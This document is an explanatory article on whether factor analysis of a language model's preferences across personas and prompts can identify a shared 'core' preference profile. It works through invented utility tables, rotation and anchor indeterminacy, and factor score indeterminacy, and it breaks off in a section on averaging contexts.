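# Can a shared preference factor in a language model be identified from its responses?

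## Preference data from many contexts, and what "shared" can mean

When asked which of two tasks it would rather do, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) will usually pick one, and it will usually pick the same one if asked again. Researchers have turned such answers into numerical scales of a model's preferences, using methods that psychologists developed for human choices. But the answers also depend on context. A model may rank tasks one way with no special instructions, another way when prompted to play a mathematician, and partly in reverse when prompted to play a sadist.

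One response is to ask the model the same questions under many such conditions and look for a component that stays the same. People often call this component the model's core preferences. Whether the answers determine it or leave the analyst to choose it is mostly a question about factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that explain many correlated measurements by a few underlying quantities.

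People look for a core set of preferences because they worry about whose preferences a model's answers express. Chatbots write in the character of a persona, by default a helpful assistant, and Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that the preferences they observe may belong to the persona and not to the model. An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in an untested role needs something that carries over between roles. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) warn, based on their measurements, that a safety guarantee that holds under one framing gives limited assurance under another. The same issue comes up in debates about AI welfare. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a being for which things can go well or badly probably needs broadly consistent preferences, so they think personas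 are more likely than models to be such beings. A set of preferences shared by all of a model's personas would count against that argument.

### Building the response matrix

A *context* is a condition under which the model answers, such as a persona, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a framing, a task or a language. An *item* is one thing the model evaluates, such as a task it might do, an outcome in the world or a questionnaire statement. The *response matrix* has one row per context and one column per item, and each cell records how favourably the model treats that item in that context. Each row is the *profile* of its context.

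The contexts vary considerably between studies. Trhlik and colleagues used five. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and had to choose between two options to continue. The fifth was the bare question. For the writing contexts, they stated the task in one line at the top of the prompt and added a line after the options instructing the model to reason within that task. The model had up to 768 tokens (fragments of words) to do so before answering. Gilg and colleagues instead assigned personas to Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They wrote fifteen paragraph-long personas, added a condition with no persona, and measured preferences over the same 500 tasks in each condition, which gives a matrix of 16 rows and 500 columns. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made shallower changes to the prompt. They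 used seven languages, varied the typing errors, capitalisation, phrasing of the question and option labels, and placed long stretches of unrelated software logs before the question.

These choices largely determine how much agreement a study finds, and a claim that preferences are "the same in every context" covers only the contexts tested. Mazeika and colleagues report high correlations between the profiles from all their variations. Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad ordering of outcome categories held across their writing tasks, but rankings within a category changed. They also found that exchange rates (for example, how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another) shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Among the seven personas that Gilg and colleagues studied most closely, no two profiles correlated above 0.51, and the "evil" persona's profile correlated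 at −0.15 with the default assistant's.

A simple way to fill the cells is to ask the model for a rating on a scale. Trhlik and colleagues give the usual objection, that models apply an absolute scale inconsistently, whereas comparing two items needs no calibration. Most recent work therefore uses forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world in the prompt, ask which the model would prefer, and require it to answer with only "A" or "B". The researcher swaps the order of the options because models tend to favour one position, and repeats the question because a model samples its answers with some randomness.

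The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of items, since $J$ items form $J(J-1)/2$ pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 queries in a single context. Trhlik and colleagues used only 50 outcomes, but asking about each pair ten times in each order across five contexts still required 122,500 answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes and did not compare every pair. Their procedure fits a provisional scale to a random set of pairs, then chooses the next batch from pairs that the scale places close together and whose items it has seldom compared, and refits the scale.

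### From choices to utilities

A choice concerns two items and a cell concerns one, so the researcher needs a model of choice to get from the first to the second. The one that Mazeika and colleagues took from the psychologist Louis Thurstone gives every item a utility that wobbles from one asking to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. On each asking the item with the higher momentary utility wins. If the two utilities wobble independently, the gap between them varies around $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$ with a standard deviation of $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$, and $x$ beats $y$ with probability

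$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The Bradley-Terry model, a close relative, replaces the normal curve with the logistic one and gives each item a single number $u$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

The list of outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues includes a ten per cent fall in global poverty ($x$) and the gift of a kayak ($y$). If a model picks the fall in poverty in 16 of 20 askings, the share is 0.8. Under Thurstone's model, with both variances set to one half so that the denominator is 1, the gap between the two means is 0.84, because $\Phi(0.84)\approx 0.8$. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap is the log-odds, $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. If the same model, playing a persona, picks the fall in poverty in only 8 of 20 askings, Thurstone's gap becomes −0.25.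 With the kayak set at zero in both contexts, the two rows of the matrix are (0.84, 0) and (−0.25, 0).

Putting the kayak at zero was a convention, since choices reveal only differences in value between options. Trhlik and colleagues similarly fix the outcome "no change" at zero. The unit of the scale raises another difficulty when the researcher fits each context separately.

The formula always fits two items, but it can fail with fifty because one number per item has to reproduce the odds for every pair at once. No set of numbers could fit a model that preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In practice the fit is good. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the chance of such a cycle at below 1% for the largest models they tested. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four domains and then predicted choices they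 had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

The same paper gives a reason not to read too much into this. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Text written after a plain exhortation to make an effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. A row of the response matrix summarises how a model answers questions about what it prefers, but on this evidence the model would not work any harder for the items at the top of the row.

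### Factors and context weights

Write $y_{cj}$ for the cell in the row of context $c$ and the column of item $j$. Factor analysis tries to rebuild the whole table from a few profiles. Each of these is a *factor*, with a value $f_{kj}$ for every item, and each context has a *context weight* $w_{ck}$ which says how strongly the factor shows up there:

$$y_{cj} = w_{c1}f_{1j} + w_{c2}f_{2j} + \dots + w_{cK}f_{Kj} + e_{cj}.$$

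One factor might be an aversion to harmful requests and another a taste for mathematics. The mathematician persona would have a large weight on the taste for mathematics, and a villain would have a small or negative weight on the aversion to harm. A factor whose weight differs across contexts is a *deviation direction*. When people speak of a core, they mean a profile present to the same degree in every context, which we call a *core profile*. The analyst has to choose $K$, the number of factors including the core, and any variation those factors don't capture is treated as noise in $e_{cj}$.

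Principal component analysis (PCA) picks weights and factors so that the leftovers are as small as possible, in the sense of the smallest sum of squares over the table:

$$\min_{w,\,f}\ \sum_{c}\sum_{j}\Big(y_{cj}-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ck}f_{kj}\Big)^{2}.$$

PCA orders its components by how much of the variance each accounts for, largest first. Researchers normally start by subtracting from each column its mean across contexts (a form of *centring*), which removes the average profile before the search for components begins. The first component then describes the main way in which contexts differ. Gilg and colleagues ran a PCA on their sixteen personas, and the first two components accounted for 52% of the variance. If they followed the usual procedure, that figure describes the spread between personas, and it would have been the same whether or not all sixteen also had a large liking in common.

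The *common factor model* looks similar and makes a stronger assumption. In the linear form that Chen and Zhang (2020) give in *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis*, with contexts in the place of their human respondents, it reads

$$y_{cj} = d_j + \sum_{k=2}^{K} w_{ck}f_{kj} + e_{cj}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e_{cj}) = \sigma_j^2.$$

The sum starts at 2 because the intercepts $d_j$, one per item, already form a profile that enters every context with weight one. Chen and Zhang show that shifting the zero point of the weights and adjusting the intercepts to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so the predictions alone can't identify that profile as the core. Changing the axes among the factors doesn't affect the predictions either.

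Unlike PCA, this model includes a term $\sigma_j^2$, a separate *unique variance* for each item. The factors have to explain only how items vary together, and variation specific to one item goes into that item's own error. PCA has no such term, so its components have to account for all the variance. Suppose that across many contexts three items each have variance 1.5 and any two of them have covariance 1, while a fourth item has variance 5 and is unrelated to the rest, perhaps because its wording sets off refusals in some contexts. The first principal component is the fourth item alone, because its variance of 5 exceeds the variance of 3.5 along the other three items' common direction. A common factor model with one deviation direction gives the first three items equal loadings (a loading is an item's value on a factor) and the fourth a loading of zero, and treats the fourth item's variance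 of 5 as unique variance. Rescaling every item to the same variance beforehand would make the two methods agree in this case, but whether to rescale is another choice the analyst has to make.

The common factor model has a separate error term for each item, and it assumes that these errors are independent once the factors are accounted for. This assumption fits poorly with utilities fitted from pairwise choices, because a chance win for one item is a chance loss for another. For yes-or-no answers, analysts can skip fitting utilities. Chen and Zhang describe versions of the model in which the probability of a response depends directly on the factors, through the same normal or logistic curve that appears in the choice formulas.

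### Three things people call shared

Published work uses "shared" for at least three different findings, which are easy to confuse because similar mathematics produces all of them. The first is that one model has a profile that is present in every context. The second is that respondents differ along a dimension that many items reflect. The third is that different models agree. An invented table contains an example of each. The numbers are utilities, and Model A and Model B are separate language models.

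| Model and context | Write a poem | Prove a theorem | Draft a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no persona | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Model A, villain | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Model B, no persona | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Model B, villain | −2 | −1 | 3 |

Model A has the same preferences in every context, so subtracting its column means leaves nothing for a centred PCA to find. In Model B, a single component accounts for 100% of the variance between the two contexts and all three items reflect it, yet the villain persona reverses the order of every pair of items. An analyst who assumed that one factor explaining all the variance meant one underlying set of preferences would be wrong about Model B and would miss Model A's stable preferences. The two models' preferences are identical without a persona, so data from that context alone can't show that Model B's preferences reverse under the villain prompt.

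The largest published example of the second sense comes from Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, one statement per request, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first principal component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in those scores. Here "shared" means shared across questionnaires, because a model's position on this one dimension is quite informative about its scores on empathy, mindfulness, emotion regulation and much else. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the dimension partly as readiness to claim inner experience and partly as a tendency to give less socially desirable answers. The models vary widely on it, from −10.3 for GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.1 for Command-R7B. Before computing the component, they standardised every score across models, which removed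 any attitude that all fifty held equally.

A leading component can also describe differences between rows when the rows all come from a single model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied PCA to the activations of models playing many roles. Activations are the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, so these data are not choices. The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan, to roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as an evaluator or a consultant. This component describes how the roles differ, but it doesn't identify preferences that a ghost and a consultant share.

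The standard reference for the third sense is the "utility convergence" of Mazeika and colleagues. They compared the utilities of many models pair by pair and found that those of more capable models are more alike. They attribute this to "a shared factor", meaning a common cause in training, probably overlapping training text. That explanation may well be right. But because the comparison is between models, a pattern they all share could still depend on the persona each was playing.

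Only the first sense amounts to a context-invariant preference. Gilg and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations, to predict one persona's utilities, and then applied it to the activations of another. Every such transfer predicted better than assuming that the two personas had the same preferences. The probe trained on the assistant even predicted some of the evil persona's preferences (a correlation of 0.24), although the two personas' preferences correlate negatively. Personas evidently share some of the machinery for representing preferences, but this doesn't mean that they prefer the same items. Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the probes' errors leaned towards the assistant, as one would expect if the assistant underlay every persona. The errors leaned mostly towards the persona on which the probe had been trained, and after adjusting for that, they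 leaned slightly more towards the mathematician than towards the assistant. They report no clear attractor that is independent of persona. The check covers one model and a handful of prompted personas, and it looks for only one kind of shared core, so it could have missed a common profile of another kind.

### Rival definitions of the core

An analyst can derive a core profile from a response matrix in several ways. The simplest is to average all the rows, or to take the row in which the model responds as its default assistant. Another is to take the strongest factor, the single profile that accounts for more of the uncentred matrix than any other. A more ambitious proposal holds that the data contain further structure, such as factors that each affect only a few items, and that this structure determines a unique set of factors, including the core. An opposing view is that analysts should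 report no single core, only the comparisons between items that come out the same in every context.

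## Why a good fit does not determine the core

Each of these definitions produces a core profile from the same response matrix. Factor models with very different cores can fit that matrix equally well, so an analyst may be unable to choose between the definitions by comparing fit. A small invented table illustrates why, using a language model's evaluations of four items in three contexts. The table contains no noise, so any disagreement between solutions comes from the analyst's choices, not from measurement error.

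| Context | Help with maths | Write a poem | Console a friend | Write an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 3 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Cynic | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Evil character | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The contexts differ only in how far value shifts from help with maths to the insult. The cynic values help with maths one point less than the default assistant does, and the insult one point more. The evil character values help with maths four points less than the cynic does, and the insult four points more. The poem and consoling a friend have the same values in every context.

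### Different factors with the same fit

Let $U$ be the response matrix, with $C$ rows and $J$ columns. Put the context weights into a matrix $A$ with $C$ rows and $K$ columns, and put the factors side by side as the $K$ columns of a matrix $B$ with $J$ rows. The factor equation from the previous section then reads

$$U = AB^{\top} + E,$$

where $E$ holds the noise and $B^{\top}$ is $B$ with its rows and columns swapped. Now take any invertible matrix $M$ with $K$ rows and $K$ columns, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $M^{-1}$, undoes. Replace $A$ with $AM$ and $B$ with $B(M^{-1})^{\top}$. The product stays the same:

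$$(AM)\big(B(M^{-1})^{\top}\big)^{\top} = A\,M M^{-1}B^{\top} = AB^{\top}.$$

Every cell gets the same prediction as before, so the new weights and factors fit exactly as well as the old ones.

The invented table shows how different two such solutions can look. One way to describe it uses the default assistant's profile, $(3,0,1,-4)$, with a weight of 1 in all three contexts, plus the deviation direction $(1,0,0,-1)$ with weights 0, −1 and −5. Applying a particular $M$ to the weights gives

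$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&-1\\1&-5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matching change to the factors leaves the default profile in place and turns the deviation direction into the evil character's profile, $(-2,0,1,1)$. The same twelve numbers can therefore also be described without a core, as two characters, the assistant and the evil character, with the cynic a mixture of 80% assistant and 20% evil character. The view that the model has stable preferences and the view that it only blends characters both fit this table perfectly.

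Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, described this as a fundamental indeterminacy of the model. They qualified the result for random weights, such as those from contexts drawn at random from a large population. The two versions are then indistinguishable if the weights follow a normal distribution or if the analyst uses only variances and covariances. If the weights are not normal, other features of their distribution may carry some information about the axes.

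The matrix $M$ has $K^2$ entries, so determining the solution takes at least $K^2$ conditions, as Cui and Xu (2025) note in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*. Their result covers yes-or-no answers and counts as well as continuous ratings, so replacing utilities with raw choices does not remove the need for these conditions.

Analysts often begin by requiring the $K$ factors to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles. This imposes $K(K+1)/2$ conditions and leaves $K(K-1)/2$ angles free, which is one for two factors, three for three and ten for five. Requiring the context weights to be orthonormal instead leaves the same number free. *When it counts* (2023) shows that, with two factors, rotating the axes through any angle, with or without a reflection, leaves the covariances unchanged.

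The proof in *When it counts* extends to any number of factors. Even after the analyst has fixed every angle, the order and signs of the factors are still undetermined. This is harmless, because reversing the sign of a factor along with its weights changes nothing of substance.

PCA returns a single answer only because it adds conditions. It requires the factors to be orthogonal to one another, requires the same of the weights, and sorts the components by variance. Even then, it can't separate two components that account for equal variance. *Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series* (2022) describes such conditions as purely statistical, since they select one representative from a set of equivalent solutions. Anderson and Rubin call them a mathematical convenience. An analyst can't use the fit to defend such a condition, because the fit would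 be the same without it. Stronger assumptions, such as each factor affecting only a few items, can remove the freedom to choose among equivalent solutions if they are true.

More data would not help either. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) stress in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that indeterminacies of this sort remain even with infinite data. Extra items can, however, separate the factors' joint contribution from the noise. Anderson and Rubin give a sufficient condition for this in the common factor model: after deleting any one item, the analyst can still find two separate groups of items, each enough to tell all the factors apart. With $m$ deviation directions, this takes at least $2m+1$ items. Response matrices with 50 or 500 items have plenty, although items that mostly duplicate each other could still fail the condition.

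A narrow confidence interval around a core profile also does not show that the responses determine the core. Cui and Xu show that the sampling error of a loading depends on which identifying conditions the analyst imposes. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary across samples under those conditions, but not how much it would change under different conditions.

### Requiring the same weight in every context

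So far, any factor could have been the core, but a core profile should be present to the same degree in every context. This requirement rules out the blend of assistant and villain, because neither character has the same weight in all three contexts. The requirement still doesn't determine a single profile, because the zero point of the weights can be shifted, as Chen and Zhang describe.

Make the first column of $A$ a column of ones, written $\mathbf{1}$, and call the first column of $B$ the core, $b$. Let $A_2$ and $B_2$ hold the remaining weights and the deviation directions. The equation becomes

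$$U = \mathbf{1}b^{\top} + A_2B_2^{\top} + E.$$

Choose any list $s$ of $K-1$ numbers, one for each deviation direction. Subtract that much of each direction from the core and add it back to the weights of every context:

$$b^{*} = b - B_2 s, \qquad A_2^{*} = A_2 + \mathbf{1}s^{\top}.$$

The prediction is then

$$\mathbf{1}b^{*\top} + A_2^{*}B_2^{\top} = \mathbf{1}b^{\top} - \mathbf{1}s^{\top}B_2^{\top} + A_2B_2^{\top} + \mathbf{1}s^{\top}B_2^{\top} = \mathbf{1}b^{\top} + A_2B_2^{\top}.$$

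The two terms in $s$ cancel. Like $b$, the new core $b^{*}$ has a weight of 1 in every context, so it also meets the definition.

Anderson and Rubin mention this shift only in a parenthesis, noting that the vector of means can absorb a non-zero average in the factors. Psychologists studying individual differences can usually treat it as a technicality, because they care about how people differ and not about the intercepts. The shift matters to anyone looking for a core, because they are studying the intercepts.

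The equal-weight requirement restricts $M$ to matrices that keep the column of ones in place. This removes only $K$ of the original $K^2$ free entries, leaving $K(K-1)$. Of these, $(K-1)^2$ only mix the deviation directions with one another and do not change the core. The other $K-1$ are the entries of $s$, which do change it. With three factors, $M$ has nine free entries before the requirement and six after it, two of which affect the core.

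Choosing a rotation for the deviation directions, which takes up much of the effort in ordinary factor analysis, therefore has no effect on the core once the core's weight is 1 everywhere. Cui and Xu prove that conditions which settle the rotation don't remove the shift. They remove it by requiring the weights on each deviation direction to average zero across respondents, which makes the intercepts equal to the average profile. This is a sound way to get a unique answer, but other anchors would fit equally well.

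The same thing happens in ordinary regression when researchers code categories as numbers. *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads* (2025) compares two codings for pairs of people in distinct roles. If one role is coded 0, the intercept is the mean outcome for that role at the start of the study. If the roles are coded 1 and −1, the intercept is the mean across both. Neither intercept is more correct than the other. In a response matrix, the corresponding choices are to anchor at the default assistant or at the average context.

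### The geometry, and three anchors

Each context's profile can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per item. Under the equal-weight equation without noise, these points all lie on a flat surface with $K-1$ dimensions, which is a line if there are two factors and a plane if there are three. The deviation directions run along this surface. The core is the point on the surface that the analyst chooses as the origin, and the context weights are each context's coordinates relative to that origin. Changing $M$ among the deviation directions turns the axes on the surface, and changing $s$ moves the origin.

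The two invented language models from the previous section are extreme cases. Model A had the same profile in every context, so its surface shrinks to a single point and the core is identifiable without an anchor. In Model B, the villain reversed all of the default assistant's preferences, so the line through the two profiles passes through zero. Either a profile of all zeros or the assistant's full profile can therefore be the core. Model B's answers fit two descriptions equally well: it has no shared preferences, or it has the assistant's preferences and the villain prompt overrides them.

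In the example with maths help and insults, the three contexts lie on a line, and every point on that line has the form

$$(t,\;0,\;1,\;-1-t).$$

The default assistant is at $t=3$, the cynic at $t=2$ and the evil character at $t=-2$. The following table gives the core under three anchors and each context's resulting weight on the deviation direction $(1,0,0,-1)$.

| Anchor | Position $t$ | Core: maths, poem, consoling, insult | Weights: default, cynic, evil |
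|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 3 | (3, 0, 1, −4) | 0, −1, −5 |
| Average of the contexts | 1 | (1, 0, 1, −2) | 2, 1, −3 |
| Point nearest zero | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 1, −0.5) | 3.5, 2.5, −1.5 |

All three rows reproduce every cell of the original table exactly. Yet the default anchor makes help with maths the favourite item by a wide margin, the average anchor ties it with consoling a friend, and the third anchor makes consoling a friend the clear favourite. Under the third anchor, the model's core preference for helping with maths is also equal to its core preference for writing an insult. An auditor who read only this profile would form a very different impression of the model from one who read only the first.

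The third anchor is the point on the line closest to zero. The squared distance from zero is $t^2 + 1 + (1+t)^2$, which is smallest at $t=-0.5$. There the core is at right angles to the deviation direction, since $(-0.5)(1) + (-0.5)(-1) = 0$. Removing as much of the deviation direction as possible from any context's profile gives the same point. Subtracting $3.5$ times $(1,0,0,-1)$ from the default assistant's profile, $2.5$ times from the cynic's and $-1.5$ times from the evil character's gives $(-0.5,0,1,-0.5)$ in each case. This anchor is attractive because it looks like what remains of the preferences after removing everything that varies. It also doesn't depend on which contexts on the line the analyst included.

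But "nearest zero" depends on where zero is, and for utilities fitted from choices that is a convention. The table above sets the poem at zero in every context. If the analyst sets help with maths at zero instead, the three rows become $(0,-3,-2,-7)$, $(0,-2,-1,-5)$ and $(0,2,3,3)$, which express exactly the same preferences. The point nearest zero is now at $t=-1/6$, and on the original scale the core is roughly $(-0.17, 0, 1, -0.83)$. Maths help, previously level with the insult, is now two thirds of a point above it. The default and average anchors avoid this problem, because changing the reference item shifts their cores by a constant without changing the differences between items. Cui and Xu deal with a similar constant for each respondent by requiring the loadings on each factor to average zero across items, which would settle where zero is, but again by convention.

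In principle $s$ can take any value, so the candidates include points far beyond any observed context. At $t=100$, for example, the core would be an absurdly strong love of mathematics. An analyst can reasonably rule this out by accepting only weighted averages of observed contexts, which confines $t$ to the range from −2 to 3. All three anchors in the table fall within that range, including the third, which is a blend of 30% default assistant and 70% evil character. The restriction narrows the candidates a lot when the profiles are similar, as they were across the prompt variations of Mazeika and colleagues, because all their weighted averages are then similar too. It narrows them much less for personas as different as the assistant and the evil character of Gilg and colleagues.

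The mechanism that produces these answers in the language model may really have an origin. For example, the model might compute the assistant's preferences and then apply a persona's adjustment to them. But Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that recovering "true" latent factors from a model with such indeterminacies takes further assumptions that the observations can't test. Evidence that the network computes preferences from a base profile would have to come from activations, training or interventions, because the response matrix would look the same whether or not it does.

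### Comparisons that need no anchor

Some conclusions come out the same for every choice of $s$. Give each item a weight, collect these weights in a list $v$, and compute the weighted sum of a context's utilities. For context $c$, with deviation weights $a_c$, the noise-free result is

$$v^{\top}u_c = v^{\top}b + v^{\top}B_2a_c.$$

If $B_2^{\top}v = 0$, the last term is zero and the sum equals $v^{\top}b$ in every context. This value is also the same for every admissible core, because $v^{\top}(b-B_2s) = v^{\top}b$. Such a weighting gives an *invariant contrast*. The weights should also add up to zero, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary and adding a constant to a whole row should not change the result.

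For the example, the condition says that maths help and the insult must get equal weight. Two contrasts are enough to generate all the rest:

- Consoling a friend minus writing a poem equals 1 in every context.
- The average of maths help and the insult, minus the poem, equals −0.5 in every context. The default assistant has $(3-4)/2$, the cynic $(2-3)/2$ and the evil character $(-2+1)/2$.

The first of these is easy to interpret. It means that the model values consoling a friend one unit more than writing a poem, whichever character it plays. The second is harder to interpret, because it means that the insult gains exactly as much value as maths help loses, and few people would call that a preference.

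An invariant contrast must keep the same size across contexts, not only the same direction. In all three contexts, the model ranks consoling a friend at least as high as the insult, but the gap is 5 for the default assistant, 4 for the cynic and 0 for the evil character. This comparison is therefore not an invariant contrast, and the core's ranking of the two depends on the anchor. At $t=-3$, which the equal-weight equation permits, the core would prefer the insult.

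In general, $J$ items and $K-1$ deviation directions leave $J-K$ independent contrasts, provided that the directions are distinct and no combination of them raises all items equally. Five hundred tasks and three factors would leave 497. Most of these contrasts would combine many items at once, though, and a comparison of two items would be invariant only if every deviation direction moved both by the same amount. Each further deviation direction removes one contrast. Suppose the researcher adds a fourth context, a stoic who values maths help at 3, the poem at 0, consoling a friend at −1 and the insult at −2. The comparison between consoling and the poem is then no longer invariant, and only one independent contrast remains.

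Xi and Bloem-Reddy give the general principle. They call anything a researcher computes from a fitted model a task, and they consider a task identifiable if its result is the same for all solutions that fit equally well. A model can therefore have serious indeterminacies and still be good enough for a particular task. The predicted value of each cell is identifiable, and so are the distance between two contexts' predicted profiles, the flat surface on which the profiles lie and the invariant contrasts. The core's highest-ranked item is identifiable only if it is the same at every point on the surface.

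### Factor score indeterminacy

In the common factor model, a respondent's answers to finitely many questions don't determine that respondent's value on a factor, even after the analyst has settled the anchor and the rotation and knows every loading exactly. Psychologists call this *factor score indeterminacy*. In a response matrix, the respondents are contexts, and their factor scores are the context weights.

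The dispute goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who explained the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests by a single factor of general intelligence, which he called *g*. In a 1928 review of Spearman's *The Abilities of Man*, Edwin Wilson observed that more than one constructed factor could serve as *g*. Peeters (2026) describes the later work in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*. In the 1930s Piaggio split *g* into a part that the tests determine and a part that they don't, and showed that the undetermined part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. Louis Guttman then extended the analysis to several correlated factors and proposed an index of how severe the indeterminacy is. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) also credits Guttman's 1955 paper when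 it names the problem.

A good fit does not determine the core because the common factor model always has more unknowns than observations. For each respondent, the researcher observes $p$ variables, but the model has $p$ unique parts plus the common factors. A principal component doesn't have this problem because it is defined as a weighted sum of the observed variables.

Guttman's construction makes the consequences concrete. Suppose the best linear estimate of a factor from the observed variables captures a share $\rho^2$ of the factor's variance. Take that estimate and add to it a random quantity that is unrelated to every observed variable and has variance $1-\rho^2$. The sum has the variance that the factor should have and the right covariance with every observed variable, and after a matching adjustment to the unique parts it satisfies every assumption of the model. So does the version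 in which the random quantity is subtracted. The correlation between these two versions is

$$\rho^2 - (1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1,$$

and no two valid versions can correlate less. Peeters works through the case of $\rho^2 = 0.5$. The estimate then correlates at about 0.71 with the factor, which many researchers would find respectable, yet the lowest correlation between two valid versions of the factor is zero. A respondent could be far above average on one and far below on the other, with identical answers and identical loadings.

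The statistician David Bartholomew did not regard this as a defect of the model. He argued in the 1980s that the factor is a random variable, that the data leave us uncertain about its value, and that it is enough to report the uncertainty. Peeters agrees that researchers should report it but denies that this solves the problem, because the best estimate of the factor doesn't behave as the model says the factor does. The estimate varies too little and correlates with the estimated unique parts. The disagreement matters little in practice to someone analysing a response matrix, because the width of Bartholomew's uncertainty and the gap between Guttman's extreme versions both depend on $\rho^2$, so they are small or large together.

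What matters is how $\rho^2$ grows with the number of variables. For a single factor that correlates equally with all $p$ variables, at $\lambda$, the formula in *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) works out to

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p\lambda^2}{1+(p-1)\lambda^2}.$$

The same paper treats 50% as the bare minimum and 80% or 90% as a more reasonable benchmark. The table below applies the formula to numbers of variables from the studies of language models.

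| Variables | $\rho^2$ at $\lambda=0.3$ | Lowest correlation | $\rho^2$ at $\lambda=0.5$ | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.34 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of variables grows without limit, and only then. The theorem applies only if each factor influences a fixed share of the variables, however many there are, and its influence relative to the noise does not approach zero. He concludes that the common factor model suits data with hundreds or thousands of variables and might not suit the traditional behavioural survey.

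By this calculation, a matrix with 500 tasks is large enough to support statements about how strongly a persona expresses a broad deviation direction. Even with weak loadings of 0.3, any two valid versions of the context weights would correlate at 0.96 or more. But if a factor concerns only harmful requests, and only 16 of the 500 tasks are harmful requests, the table's row for 16 items applies instead. Short questionnaires also have few items, so they have the same problem.

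The number of variables still matters when the personas are treated as a fixed list rather than a random sample. Cui and Xu estimate each respondent's factor values as unknown constants and find that the estimates converge on the truth only if the numbers of respondents and variables both grow. In their basic case, the average squared error of the factor values is roughly inversely proportional to the number of variables, and that of the loadings to the number of respondents. Sixteen personas are therefore few for estimating the factor profiles, however many tasks each persona evaluates, unless the noise in each cell is small.

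The indeterminacy is most serious for the core itself if the analyst transposes the matrix. Following Spearman's approach, the analyst could treat the contexts as tests and the items as the people who took them, then look for a common factor behind the ratings that all personas give. The core profile is then a list of factor scores, one per item, and each context is a variable. Trhlik and colleagues had five contexts. If five profiles all correlated at 0.25 with one another, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$, two core profiles that both satisfied the model could have a correlation as low as 0.25. Adding contexts would raise $\rho^2$, but adding items would not.

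An analyst can avoid this indeterminacy by defining the core as a weighted sum of the observed profiles, such as their average or a principal component. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* discusses the drawback of this approach. The scores become determinate, but only because the observed variables now make up the factor, whereas in the common factor model the factor causes them. A core computed this way summarizes the preferences that the language model expressed in those contexts and no longer represents a hidden set of preferences that produced them.

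## The view that the core is the average context or the default assistant

An analyst who defines the core as a weighted sum of the observed profiles must choose the weights. One view spreads them over many contexts and calls the resulting average the core. The other puts all the weight on the context in which the model responds as its default assistant. In both cases, the analyst computes the core directly from the rows of the response matrix. The result therefore doesn't depend on the number of factors, which is a practical advantage over the factor models of the previous section.

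### The two-way decomposition

The average comes out of a simple model that splits each cell of the matrix into four parts:

$$y_{cj} = m + r_c + t_j + d_{cj}.$$

The grand mean $m$ is the average of the whole table. The context effect $r_c$ shifts every item in context $c$ by the same amount, and the item effect $t_j$ shifts item $j$ by the same amount in every context. The interaction $d_{cj}$ is what remains, such as a villain's particular liking for threats. On this view, the core profile is the list of item effects.

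The equation alone does not determine the item effects. An analyst could add 2 to the effect of one item, subtract 2 from that item's interaction in every context, and leave every cell unchanged. To remove this freedom, the analyst gives each context a weight $p_c$, with the weights adding up to one, and requires the context effects and the interactions to cancel out under those weights:

$$\sum_c p_c r_c = 0, \qquad \sum_c p_c d_{cj} = 0 \ \text{ for every item } j.$$

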